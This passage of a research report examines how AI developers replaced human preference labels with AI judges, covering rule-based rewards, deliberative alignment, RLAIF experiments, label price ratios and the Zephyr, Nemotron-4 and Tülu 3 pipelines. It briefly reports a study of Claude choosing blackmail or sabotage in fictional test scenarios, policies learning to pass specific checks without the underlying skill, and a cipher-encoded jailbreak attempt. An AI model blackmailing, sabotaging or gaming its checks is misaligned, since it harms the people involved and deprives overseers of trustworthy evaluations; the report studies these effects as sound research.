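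Mu and colleagues trained a policy using a reward model built on outdated safety data. Its responses to harmful requests never exactly matched the refusal style that the current rules required. When they added rule-based rewards and kept the old data, 75% of them did. The share of safe requests that the policy refused also fell by about 10 percentage points.

### Deliberative alignment

In Constitutional AI's second stage and in OpenAI's rule-based rewards, the judge works from the rules but the policy has to infer them from its rewards. In December 2024 OpenAI described a way to teach them directly to its o-series of reasoning models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives the steps:

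1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It puts the relevant safety rules in front of each prompt, and the model reasons about them before it answers. A judge with access to the rules filters the results.
3. It removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers. To reproduce that reasoning, the model now has to have learned the rules.
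4. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which the judge again has the rules and supplies the reward.

In one example, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution code how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website. The o1 model decodes the message, works out that the user wants help evading the police, recalls the rule against assisting wrongdoing and refuses.

People write the rules but don't write or label the reasoning or the answers. OpenAI calls the method scalable and describes the "heavy dependence on human-labeled data" of standard safety training as a major challenge, but does not mention price. It also argues on grounds of quality that a model that has to infer the rules from labelled examples needs many of them and still gets the boundaries wrong, and that a model that answers instantly can't reason through a borderline case.

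OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting attempts to bypass its safety training and at avoiding needless refusals. But o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety data, most obviously in its ability to reason, so the comparison can't show whether dropping human labels helped, or by how much.

### The judge's own biases

A judge model may misapply even a well-written rule and pass its mistakes on to the policy during training. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that moving safety feedback from people to models reduces human supervision and could magnify the models' biases. They recommend checking the judge's accuracy, measuring its biases and possibly combining its judgements with human data. Bai and colleagues worried that developers who need less human feedback might release models that people have hardly observed. They hoped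 that written principles and visible reasoning would make the judge's decisions easier to inspect.

People can read a principle and still not know how a judge will interpret "harmful". OpenAI's narrow propositions are easier to check, because people can label a few hundred answers and count the judge's errors. OpenAI used similar judgements to train the model and to test it, which created a risk of circularity. The rule-trained model beat the one trained on human labels by 3.3 points of F1 in the automatic tests and by 5.4 in the blind human evaluation, which used different prompts, so the judge does not seem to have inflated the result.

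Anthropic later found a case in which its reward model did have a blind spot. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional scenarios in which Claude could blackmail someone or sabotage a rival's work to reach a goal. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude on the answers in which an AI judge found that it had behaved well. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Selecting answers with Anthropic's RLHF reward model instead worked even less well. The researchers believe that the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging how to behave in such situations.

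They got much better results from a small set of conversations in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. Claude rewrote each answer using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Training on the rewritten answers reduced misconduct to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. The written principles evidently added something that the model did not apply unprompted, although Claude still had to interpret them.

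Human labels have biases too, as the evasive assistant and the American hotline number show. But a developer can consult many people, whose errors may partly cancel out, while a single judge model can repeat the same error in every label.

### Current practice

Anthropic now uses its constitution for more than comparing answers. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that gives reasons, because it wants Claude to handle situations that no rule anticipates. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and answers, rank possible responses, and generate material that teaches later models about the constitution.

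The change was gradual. Kutasov and colleagues report that for Claude 4, released in 2025, most of the data for training helpful, honest and harmless behaviour was still standard RLHF data from chats. Anthropic also still hires people. The report it released with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 has a section on crowd workers.

In May 2024, OpenAI published the first draft of its rulebook, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2024). According to RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning*, OpenAI originally intended it partly for researchers and data labellers to use when creating data for RLHF. A company that publishes written rules may therefore still pay people to label data.

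Much of the human work at OpenAI now goes into writing the rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that dozens of employees have written parts of the document and that anyone at the company can propose changes. The Model Spec usually describes how models should behave zero to three months ahead. Written rules remove the wait for new labels, but the model still has to be retrained, and training can lag behind a revision. OpenAI says that deliberative alignment helps models generalise as intended but is not a complete solution.

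Rules work best where a judge can answer yes or no. Mu and colleagues suggested keeping human comparisons alongside the rules for more subjective qualities, such as whether an essay is coherent. Developers later extended the approach to harder questions with rubrics written by experts.

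## Google's comparison of human and AI labels, and the published price ratios

Anthropic and OpenAI changed the labeller and the instructions at the same time, so their results can't show whether an AI judge does the same job as well as people do. In 2023, Google researchers tested this by having a model relabel comparisons that people had already labelled, then training one policy on each set of labels (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*). They estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as the human labels.

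### One set of comparisons, two labellers

The experiment covered three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully in conversation, and answering harmlessly in conversation. The human labels for summaries came from 92,000 comparisons that OpenAI had published, and those for the two conversation tasks came from Anthropic's public datasets, with over 40,000 comparisons each. The large version of PaLM 2, Google's main language model at the time, supplied the AI labels. Each policy was a much smaller version of the same model.

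When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the large model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, usually the first. The smallest version did so in 56%. They therefore ran every comparison twice, once in each order, and averaged the resulting probabilities.

On summaries, the AI labels matched the human ones 78% of the time. OpenAI's annotators had agreed with one another 73 to 77% of the time, but this comparison may favour the AI, because Lee and colleagues measured the 78% only on pairs where the annotator had been confident, which are presumably easier. The AI labels matched human ones less often on helpfulness (69%) and harmlessness (72%).

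Human raters then assessed the finished policies, along with a baseline that had only had supervised fine-tuning:

| Measure | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the baseline | 73% | 71% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the baseline | 64% | 63% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 76% | 88% |
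| The same, corrected for length | 78% | 91% |

The small differences on summaries and helpfulness were not statistically significant. When raters compared the two policies directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness.

Raters tend to favour longer answers, and both trained policies wrote summaries of about 160 characters, compared with the baseline's 132, so Lee and colleagues corrected for length. They fitted a model that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal lengths. The correction removed more than half of the lead over the baseline on summaries, both for the policy trained on human labels and for the one trained on AI labels.

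The policy trained on AI labels clearly did better on harmlessness than the one trained on human labels, but raters only marked each answer as harmful or harmless. A policy that refused every request would have scored 100%, so the result can't show which policy would have made the better assistant.

### Worse predictions, equal policies

Reward models trained on AI labels were worse than those trained on human labels at predicting which answer people would choose. They were right 74.2% of the time on summaries, compared with 79.3% for the human-trained models. For helpfulness the figures were 67.8% and 76.0%, and for harmlessness 69.7% and 72.1%. The human-trained models had an advantage because the test comparisons came from the same datasets as their training labels.

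Still, the policies were equal or better, so this kind of accuracy seems to be a poor guide to a reward model's usefulness. In another Google experiment, a more detailed prompt for the judge produced a reward model that predicted people's choices less accurately (74.2% against 77.9%), yet raters preferred the resulting policy 59% of the time. Meta found that GPT-4 predicted its annotators' choices less accurately than Meta's own reward models did, but this is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4's labels would have trained a worse chatbot.

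Combining human and AI labels did not help. A policy trained on both beat the baseline on summaries 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone in the same experiment. The difference was not significant.

Lee and colleagues also tried direct RLAIF, which drops the reward model and has the judge score every answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. With the smallest PaLM 2 as judge, the policy beat the baseline on summaries 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same judge's labels were used to train a reward model. The researchers think this is partly because a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's answers grow less like those in its training data, a problem that direct scoring avoids.

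For summaries and helpfulness, human labels worked as well as AI labels, so the remaining reasons to switch were price and speed. Lee and colleagues call human labels expensive and AI labels quicker to collect. But they tested small policies on tasks that an ordinary crowdworker can judge, so the result may not carry over to advanced mathematics or medicine.

### The "over 10x" estimate, line by line

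The estimate covers one comparison of two summaries. The judge reads 830 tokens of instructions, post and summaries, and writes 61 tokens of reasoning. In 2023 GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written. The judge makes two passes, one for each order:

AI label = 2 × (830 × $0.03/1,000 + 61 × $0.06/1,000) = 2 × ($0.0249 + $0.0037) ≈ $0.06

For the human price, Lee and colleagues used Google Cloud's labelling service, which charged $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words. The midpoint is about $0.11 per unit, and the post and its two summaries come to 304 words on average:

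Human label = 304 × $0.11/50 ≈ $0.67

Before rounding, the ratio is about 11.7 to 1.

Google paid neither price, because the AI labels in its experiment came from PaLM 2, not GPT-4, and the human labels came free with the public datasets. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, later repeated the $0.67 as though Google had spent it. The human figure is a list price for simple classification by crowdworkers. Experts would have cost more and raised the ratio. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of training annotators, which would raise the ratio, and the cost of setting up the AI judge, which would lower it.

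The estimate for AI labels is fairly close to actual spending. *JudgeLM* (2023) describes a dataset of 100,000 GPT-4 judgements that cost about $4,000, or 4 cents each.

At the estimated prices, labelling all 92,000 summary comparisons would have cost about $61,000 with people and $5,000 with GPT-4. That difference could determine which method a university group chooses, but it seems very unlikely to do so for Google.

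### Later ratios

Tencent researchers published a much larger ratio. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 compare nine answers to each prompt, at an average cost of ¥0.32 per prompt. They put human annotation at ¥6.3 per pair, with three annotators labelling each pair, and at about ¥150 per prompt. These two human figures don't match, because nine answers make 36 pairs, and 36 × ¥6.3 is ¥227. The ¥150 figure would fit two annotators per pair at ¥2.1 each, since 36 × ¥4.2 is ¥151, but Li and colleagues don't explain it.

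Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, priced the simpler job of deciding whether a German TikTok comment was hostile to immigrants. They paid $416 for human labels on 5,000 comments and $28 for GPT-5.2's labels on 25,974. Their headline figure, that AI labelling costs a tenth as much, compares whole projects of different sizes. Per comment, the ratio is about 77 to 1. The extra AI labels used up only a small part of the saving, and classifiers trained on the large AI-labelled set beat those trained on the smaller human-labelled one.

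In November 2026, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues compared human and AI preference data at equal budgets in *Human or Synthetic?*. They priced a human comparison at $1.30 and an AI comparison at about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. The AI prices include both writing the conversation and judging.

| Source | What one unit is | Human price | AI price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
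| Lee and colleagues, 2023 prices | One comparison of two summaries | $0.67 | $0.057 | 12:1 |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | One prompt with nine answers (36 pairs) | ¥150 as stated, ¥227 from the price per pair | ¥0.32 | 470:1 or 710:1 |
| Lambert, 2026 | One piece of preference data | $1 to over $10 | Under $0.01 | Over 100:1, and over 1,000:1 at the top |
| Hakimi and colleagues, 2026 | One comment classified | $0.083 | $0.001 | 77:1 |
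| Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 | One helpfulness comparison | $1.30 | $0.0102 | 127:1 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 | One summary comparison | $1.30 | $0.0194 | 67:1 |

Much of the spread in these ratios comes from how many judgements go into one label. Banerjee and colleagues took the majority of 32 votes from their AI judge on every pair, and those votes account for nearly all of the AI cost. With two votes, as in the Google experiment, a helpfulness comparison would cost about $0.0008 and the ratio would rise from 127:1 to roughly 1,700:1. Li and colleagues counted three annotators per pair, and their ratio would fall to about 240:1 with one.

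The labelling jobs also differ. A typical TikTok comment in the German study had 14 words, so a person could label it for 8 cents, while Lambert's top price is for work that probably takes an expert some time. The human prices are also less reliable than they look. Banerjee and colleagues derived their $1.30 from a different task, a 2022 project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers.

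### Has the gap widened?

The price gap between human and AI labels has almost certainly widened, because AI labels have become far cheaper and there is no sign that human ones have. By February 2025, Raghavendra and colleagues were paying $0.0011 for each GPT-4o preference label on school mathematics. GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens, a twelfth of GPT-4's price in 2023.

The published ratios can't be used to measure the change because each covers a different job. Repricing Google's comparison is a fairer test. In July 2026, Qwen3-32B, the open model that Banerjee and colleagues used as their judge, cost $0.29 per million tokens read and $0.59 per million written. At those rates, Google's two passes would cost $0.0006 instead of $0.057. But newer judges reason at greater length. Qwen wrote about 680 tokens for each judgement of a pair of summaries, compared with 61 in Google's estimate.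 With that longer output, the cost would be about $0.0013, and the ratio would be about 500 to 1 if the human price were still $0.67.

The rise in the price ratio from 12:1 in 2023 to 500:1 in 2026 adds little to the percentage a developer saves by switching to AI labels. The switch cuts the labelling bill by 91% at the first ratio and 99.8% at the second. A developer that still bought human labels in 2023 probably had reasons that a larger saving would not change. The lower price does let a developer buy far more labels with the same budget. For $10,000, it could get about 15,000 human comparisons, 175,000 from GPT-4 in 2023, or nearly 8 million AI comparisons at the 2026 price. By 2026, the falling price was mainly helping developers use more feedback, which is as much a matter of scalability as of cost.

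### Noise and bias

Cheap labels are worth buying only if they train the policy to do the right thing. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise is random error, and collecting more labels reduces its effect. Suppose people pick the better of two answers 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority of three people will be right 78% of the time, and the majority of nine will be right 90% of the time. More labels don't correct bias in the same way, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer will make the same mistakes each time it votes.

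In tests by Banerjee and colleagues, the judge voted 32 times on each helpfulness pair, and on average 92% of those votes went to the same answer. They point out that a judge can be this consistent and still be wrong.

Li and colleagues saw the effect of such a bias when they trained a policy on GPT-3.5's labels. Raters preferred the new policy's answers to the old one's in 58% of comparisons, but the share of answers that properly met the request fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. The drop was 11 of the 240 test prompts, so its size is uncertain, though the policy's scores on standard benchmarks also fell. GPT-3.5 had favoured detail and presentation, and its labels on multiple-choice questions were right only 48% of the time.

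By 2024 the team had added an automatic check to the AI feedback, because the cheap labels alone were making its model worse. They compared each final answer with the known correct one, and used the judge only to rank the reasoning in answers that passed. This raised the accuracy of the multiple-choice labels to 82%, and 65% of the policy's answers now met the request. The check cost an extra ¥0.03 per prompt, not counting the work of writing the answer keys.

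*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested AI judges for 12 kinds of bias, including length and position bias, and found that even strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several. Small choices by the developer can introduce other biases. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge became too lenient when most of the worked examples in its prompt ended in "yes", but examples that mostly ended in "no" did not make it correspondingly strict. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with people was between 0.17 and 0.36, compared with 0.69 between people.

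Lambert's rule has exceptions for both AI and human labels. The judge in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) was noisy as well as biased. On 43% of pairs, it gave its less common verdict at least a fifth of the time. Some of the noise in human labels, meanwhile, isn't error. A speaker at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, argued that annotators often disagree because they hold different views. Using a single judge that answers consistently hides this disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

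The test at equal budgets fits the rule fairly well. Banerjee and colleagues trained three small open models on between $100 and $1,000 worth of human or AI data, and AI data did at least as well at every budget. But adding more AI data soon stopped helping. On helpfulness, one model's win rate fell from 88% to 79% when the budget rose to $1,000. Human data kept improving the models, and at $13,000 it overtook the best AI result on helpfulness for two of the three, though it never caught up on summaries.

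An AI judge scored these results and may have favoured the AI data. The two sets also contained different conversations, so labels were not the only difference. Human data varied a great deal in quality. Training on one set, whose preferences came from votes on Reddit comments, made all three models worse. Lee and colleagues had got no meaningful gain from the same dataset with either human or AI labels.

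### How many human labels can a judge save?

Developers also use labels to measure how good a model is, and there is a mathematical limit on how far AI judges can replace human labels for this purpose. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) consider a developer that wants to know how often a new model is right and has unlimited free verdicts from an AI judge, plus a small number of reliable human labels. The developer can average the judge's verdicts over many answers, use the human labels to estimate the judge's average error, and subtract that error.

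The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With the best possible correction, each human label does the work of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers are, ρ² can't exceed one half. The factor is then at most 2, so the developer still needs at least half of the human labels.

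For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge is also right 90 times because it approves 85 of the correct answers and rejects five of the ten wrong ones. The correlation is 0.44 and the factor is 1.25, so a developer that needed 1,000 human labels would need 800. A judge that approved everything would also be right 90% of the time, but the developer would still need all 1,000 labels. High agreement with people is therefore poor evidence that a judge can replace them, although developers often cite it.

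In experiments on two benchmarks, AI judges could reduce the number of human labels needed by more than a factor of 2 only when the best models judged a much weaker one. The limit is higher when judging an answer is easier than producing one. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates can reduce the human labels needed by up to a factor of 4. The same argument applies to crowdworkers, who can't replace experts either if they are less reliable than the model.

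The theorem does not apply to training, where a judge can help without being better than the policy. In Google's direct RLAIF experiment on helpfulness, the judge was the same model that the policy started from, and raters still preferred the trained policy to the original 66% of the time. Human labels are thus easier to replace in training than in testing, and a company could stop buying them for training but still need people to evaluate its newest model.

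### Choosing who labels what

Simply pooling human and AI labels has had disappointing results, though a developer might still do best to use both if people and AI judges make different mistakes. Google saw no gain from pooling, and Banerjee and colleagues found that mixtures at a fixed $13,000 budget generally did worse than the better of the two sources alone. For one model's summaries, every mixture won between 52% and 56% of comparisons, while human data alone won 59% and AI data alone won 72%.

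Miranda, Wang and colleagues, in *Hybrid Preferences*, instead trained a router that decides whether a person or a model should label each comparison, and report that this produced better labels. Routing can also keep most of the saving from AI labels. If a human label costs $1 and an AI label costs 1 cent, labelling 10,000 comparisons would cost $10,000 with people and $100 with an AI judge. Sending the 500 hardest to people and the other 95% to the judge would cost $595, of which $500 would still go to people.

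High stakes are another reason, besides difficulty, to send a comparison to a person. Despite their results, Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, where an AI judge's bias could do serious harm.

Developers adopted AI judges as a cheaper alternative to human labellers, but a strong judge that reasons before it scores costs much more to run than a reward model. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every rollout, so developers try to use these judges sparingly. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* describes a system that uses the reward model for most answers and the judge only for answers whose reward-model scores are uncertain.

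## Zephyr, Nemotron-4 and Tülu 3: post-training with little human labelling

In 2023, a group without Meta's budget could reuse the few public sets of human comparisons or have a stronger model produce new comparisons. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took the second approach in *UltraFeedback*. They wrote that money, time and annotators' knowledge all limit human preference data, especially for open-source researchers. They argued that AI feedback costs less to expand and improves as the judge models improve.

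### UltraFeedback and Zephyr

Cui and colleagues took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they randomly picked four models from a pool of 17, which ranged from small open models to GPT-4, and collected an answer from each. GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave reasons for its scores. It scored the four answers together, which was meant to keep the scoring consistent.

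The scores yielded 340,025 comparisons. Outsiders estimate that a human comparison costs $1 to $10, which would put the cost of buying that many at $340,000 to $3.4 million.

A reward model trained only on GPT-4's scores agreed with human annotators 66.8% of the time, averaged over four public datasets. When Cui and colleagues also trained it on human comparisons from three of those datasets, the average rose to 71.0%. Nearly all of the gain came on those three, while accuracy on the fourth went from 65.1% to 65.2%. The reward model seems mainly to have learned the habits of particular groups of annotators from the human data.

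The best-known model trained on UltraFeedback is Zephyr, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started with Mistral 7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, and bought no human annotation. They first fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. Then, for each UltraFeedback prompt, they labelled the answer with the highest average score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected.

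They trained on these pairs with DPO, the method Meta later used for Llama 3. Its loss compares the policy with the fine-tuned model it started from:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

Here π is the probability that the policy writes a given answer, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model does. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With Zephyr's β of 0.1, the loss falls to 0.49 if the policy becomes ten times as likely to write the chosen answer and a tenth as likely to write the rejected one. A run took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors, which would have cost about $35 to $230 at 2023 rental prices.

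Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-part chat questions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which Meta had trained on 1.4 million human comparisons, scored 6.86. Llama 2 was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, with 92.7% to Zephyr's 90.6%. The two differed in their base models as well as their labels, so these scores are a poor test of the labels. GPT-4 graded the answers on both benchmarks, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that it favours models trained on its own output. Zephyr was much worse than the leading commercial models at mathematics and coding, and the team did not try to make it safe.

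Still, a small team had produced a competitive chatbot without a labelling budget. Groups like this used AI labels because they could afford hardly any human ones.

### Nemotron-4: a rich company with 20,000 human examples

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) says that models generated over 98% of the data for fine-tuning its 340-billion-parameter model. People supplied about 20,000 examples, half for supervised fine-tuning and half for training a reward model. The chipmaker could have bought human data in bulk, but it relied on models because collecting high-quality human data is, in its words, "a time-consuming and costly endeavor".

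The human examples were only 2% of the data, but a few thousand careful human ratings shaped a far larger amount of synthetic data. Annotators rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the reward model learned to predict each rating separately, which made it less likely to mistake a long answer for a helpful one. NVIDIA had been using an AI judge to rank answers. On the hardest chat comparisons in a public test, the judge was right only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the reward model was right 87% of the time. NVIDIA therefore switched to the reward model and used it to help build training sets of 160,000 and 300,000 comparisons. The count of 20,000 human examples also leaves out several public datasets that contain human work.

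For some prompts, NVIDIA needed neither a judge nor a reward model. When a mathematics question had a known answer, or a program could check whether a reply followed the prompt's instructions, NVIDIA labelled a correct response as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. This was five months before the term RLVR was introduced, but NVIDIA used the checks to make comparisons rather than directly as a reward.

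NVIDIA's reported training speeds imply about 11.5 million processor-hours for the first 8 trillion tokens of pretraining, or $23 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. A set of human comparisons as large as Llama 2's, which Lambert priced at about $8 million, would have added roughly a third to that. NVIDIA could presumably have paid this, but the sum is large enough to make its stated reason believable.

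NVIDIA also had a commercial reason to rely on synthetic data, because it released Nemotron-4 partly as a tool for generating such data. It describes the model's own training as a demonstration of how well that works, which would have been less convincing if most of the labels had come from people.

### Tülu 3's preference data

Ai2, the institute behind Olmo 3, wanted an open recipe that could match commercial post-training. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how Ai2 trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO on AI-judged comparisons, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert, whose estimates appear throughout this report, had also worked on Zephyr.

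Ai2 adapted UltraFeedback's method, with GPT-4o as the judge, and selected the preferred and rejected answers the same way Zephyr's developers had. The full collection held 354,192 comparisons. Ai2 trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about 271,000 of them and the 70-billion-parameter model on about 334,000.

In Ai2's experiments, adding comparisons on new prompts improved the model, but making more pairs from the same prompts did not. Expanding UltraFeedback this way from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 left the average score about the same. Including answers from Ai2's own fine-tuned model also helped, for much the same reason that Meta kept buying fresh comparisons of Llama 2's answers.

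Lambert and colleagues also took prompts from public preference datasets, including the human-labelled one NVIDIA had used for its reward model, and generated new answers and AI labels for them. Models trained on the new versions did better than those trained on the originals. This doesn't show that GPT-4o judged better than people, because the answers had changed too, and were probably better because newer models wrote them.

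Lambert and colleagues say that synthetic data in general is cheaper to obtain than human-written data, easier to customise, and able to draw on a model's wide knowledge. They chose GPT-4o over other judges partly because it cost less per request. Computing requirements also influenced their choice of DPO for the preference stage. Reinforcement learning with a reward model gave similar or slightly lower scores and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took four hours on one.

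### The first RLVR

Tülu 3 introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for its last stage. Lambert and colleagues present the method as new but also as a simplified form of earlier work, some of which had already used answer checks to train models in mathematics. They extended it to following precise instructions and made it one stage in training a general assistant.

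Ai2 calculated the reward as follows:

reward = v − β × drift

Here v is 10 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it doesn't. The drift term measures how far the policy has moved from the model at the start of this stage. Ai2 set β to 0.05 for the 8-billion-parameter model, so a drift of 20 would reduce the reward for a correct answer from 10 to 9. An answer that reached the length limit before finishing received −10.

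There were 29,946 prompts of three kinds:

| Task | Prompts | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 7,473 | The final number matches the answer key |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 7,500 | The extracted answer matches the answer key |
| Precise instructions | 14,973 | A program tests the constraint, such as "exactly 3 paragraphs" |

Even matching an answer to a key took some care, because models often did not use the requested format on MATH. Ai2's software therefore looked for the answer in three ways. When Ai2 tested models with this flexible checker, their scores sometimes rose by up to 10 points, because a stricter one would have marked many correct answers as wrong.

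Lambert and colleagues say they picked these tasks because checking them was relatively straightforward, and they left harder checks, such as running code, to later work. Ready-made data clearly influenced the choice too, since both mathematics sets came with answers that Ai2 didn't have to pay for. Ai2 made the precise instructions by combining existing prompts with known types of constraint, and could use one checking function for every prompt with the same type. All three tasks also matched benchmarks that Ai2 was already using to track progress. In experiments on GSM8K alone, training went through the questions about 13 times.

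Ai2 had already replaced people with GPT-4o in the previous stage, so introducing RLVR saved it no money on human preferences. An early move to RLVR in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that human labels in mathematics were too expensive.

RLVR replaced a reward model trained on AI judgements, and there is some evidence that it gave a better signal. When Ai2 added a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward, results on GSM8K were worse and average scores were noisier than with the verifiable reward alone. But that reward model was trained on AI judgements, so the experiment doesn't show how one trained on expert human labels would have done.

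### What each stage added

The gains reported by Lambert and colleagues depend on the size of the model:

| Model and test | After supervised fine-tuning | After AI-judged preferences | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, average of 12 tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 8B, GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| 8B, MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 8B, precise instructions | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| 70B, average of 12 tests | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
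| 70B, MATH | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| 405B, average of 10 tests | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| 405B, MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |

For the two smaller models, nearly all the improvement after supervised fine-tuning came from AI-judged preferences. RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score by only 0.4 points, and the final RLVR run used about 6.5 times as much processor time as DPO. Someone looking only at these two models in November 2024 could reasonably have concluded that RLVR was a minor last step.

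The results were different for the largest model, which Ai2 trained later. For RLVR, Ai2 used only MATH questions, because the model already did very well on GSM8K and the precise instructions had not helped much in early runs. Training on AI-judged preferences had lowered the model's MATH score by 3.5 points. RLVR then raised it by 7.4 points in 75 training steps, and the score was still climbing when Ai2 stopped for lack of computing power, so the method was by then limited by computing rather than labels.

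The gains on precise instructions did not carry over well to new types of constraint. Lambert and colleagues wrote a test with 52 types that the model had not practised. After RLVR, the 8-billion-parameter model met these only 24.3% of the time, up from 23.9% before, compared with 82.4% for familiar types. Loosening the drift penalty also tended to lower average scores, as the policy became better at passing checks and worse at other things. Even when the checks are objective, a policy can learn to pass those particular checks without learning the skill they are meant to test.

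### From Tülu 3 to Olmo 3

Ai2 used the same sequence of stages for its own Olmo models. Tülu 3's version of RLVR had still needed a reward model, because it used a second network to predict the reward, and that network worked best when it started as a copy of a reward model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that the 32-billion-parameter model no longer needed a reward model after Ai2 switched to GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt.

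By the end of 2025, Ai2 was training reasoning models this way. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and describes the larger reasoning model as the strongest whose data and training steps are all public. DPO and RLVR remained the last two stages for both the reasoning models and the ordinary assistants, so Ai2 still used preference data alongside verifiable rewards.

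Reducing human labelling did not make the data cheap. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), Ai2 spent about 4.9 million processor-hours on the Frontier supercomputer generating synthetic data for Olmo 3. This included supervised examples, preference data and trial attempts at RLVR problems, which Ai2 used to discard problems the model already solved too often. Even at an illustrative 50 cents an hour, the total would be about $2.5 million, more than the $100,000 to $1 million that Lambert gave for a serious human preference dataset. The comparison is inexact, because people could hardly have written so much material at any price. But a group that avoids labelling costs may still spend more on data overall.

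### Did the feedback help, or only the stronger model?

Zephyr learned first from GPT-3.5's answers and then from the feedback of GPT-4, a much better model. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues asked whether the feedback itself caused the improvement, or whether any training that used GPT-4 would have helped as much.

One study trained several open base models on the same set of prompts in different ways. Some models imitated GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts. Others imitated GPT-3.5 on 10% of the prompts and then learned from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%, which improved their win rate by more than 10 percentage points in many cases. But models that only imitated GPT-4's answers did as well or better. When GPT-4 both wrote the example answers and acted as judge, the feedback added little or nothing. Results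 were similar when Claude filled both roles.

The test should have favoured feedback, because the model that judged during training also graded the final results. Sharma and colleagues suggest an explanation using a simulation with 100 possible answers ranked by quality. A strong teacher mostly gives answers around the 80th percentile, and a weak student gives answers around the 40th. Training the student on comparisons between its own answers improves it, but it still ends up behind a model that copies the teacher, because the pairs contain too few very good answers to learn from.

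They also point out that people find it easier to compare answers than to write them, but having a model compare two answers can cost more than having it write one, because it has to read the prompt and both answers.

Tunstall and colleagues also tried imitation, giving Zephyr extra supervised training on UltraFeedback's highest-rated answers. Its MT-Bench score fell from 6.64 to 6.19, whereas using DPO instead raised it to 7.00. The UltraFeedback answers came from a mixture of 17 models, so this was not the same as imitating GPT-4 throughout.

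Tülu 3 is harder to explain. Strong models such as GPT-4o had written much of its supervised data, so the AI judge had little advantage over them. Preference training still raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 31.5% to 42.0% on MATH, a test marked against an answer key rather than by an AI. New prompts and new answers from other strong models may account for some of the gain. Sharma and colleagues' finding probably applies best to the early open models, whose supervised data came from GPT-3.5.

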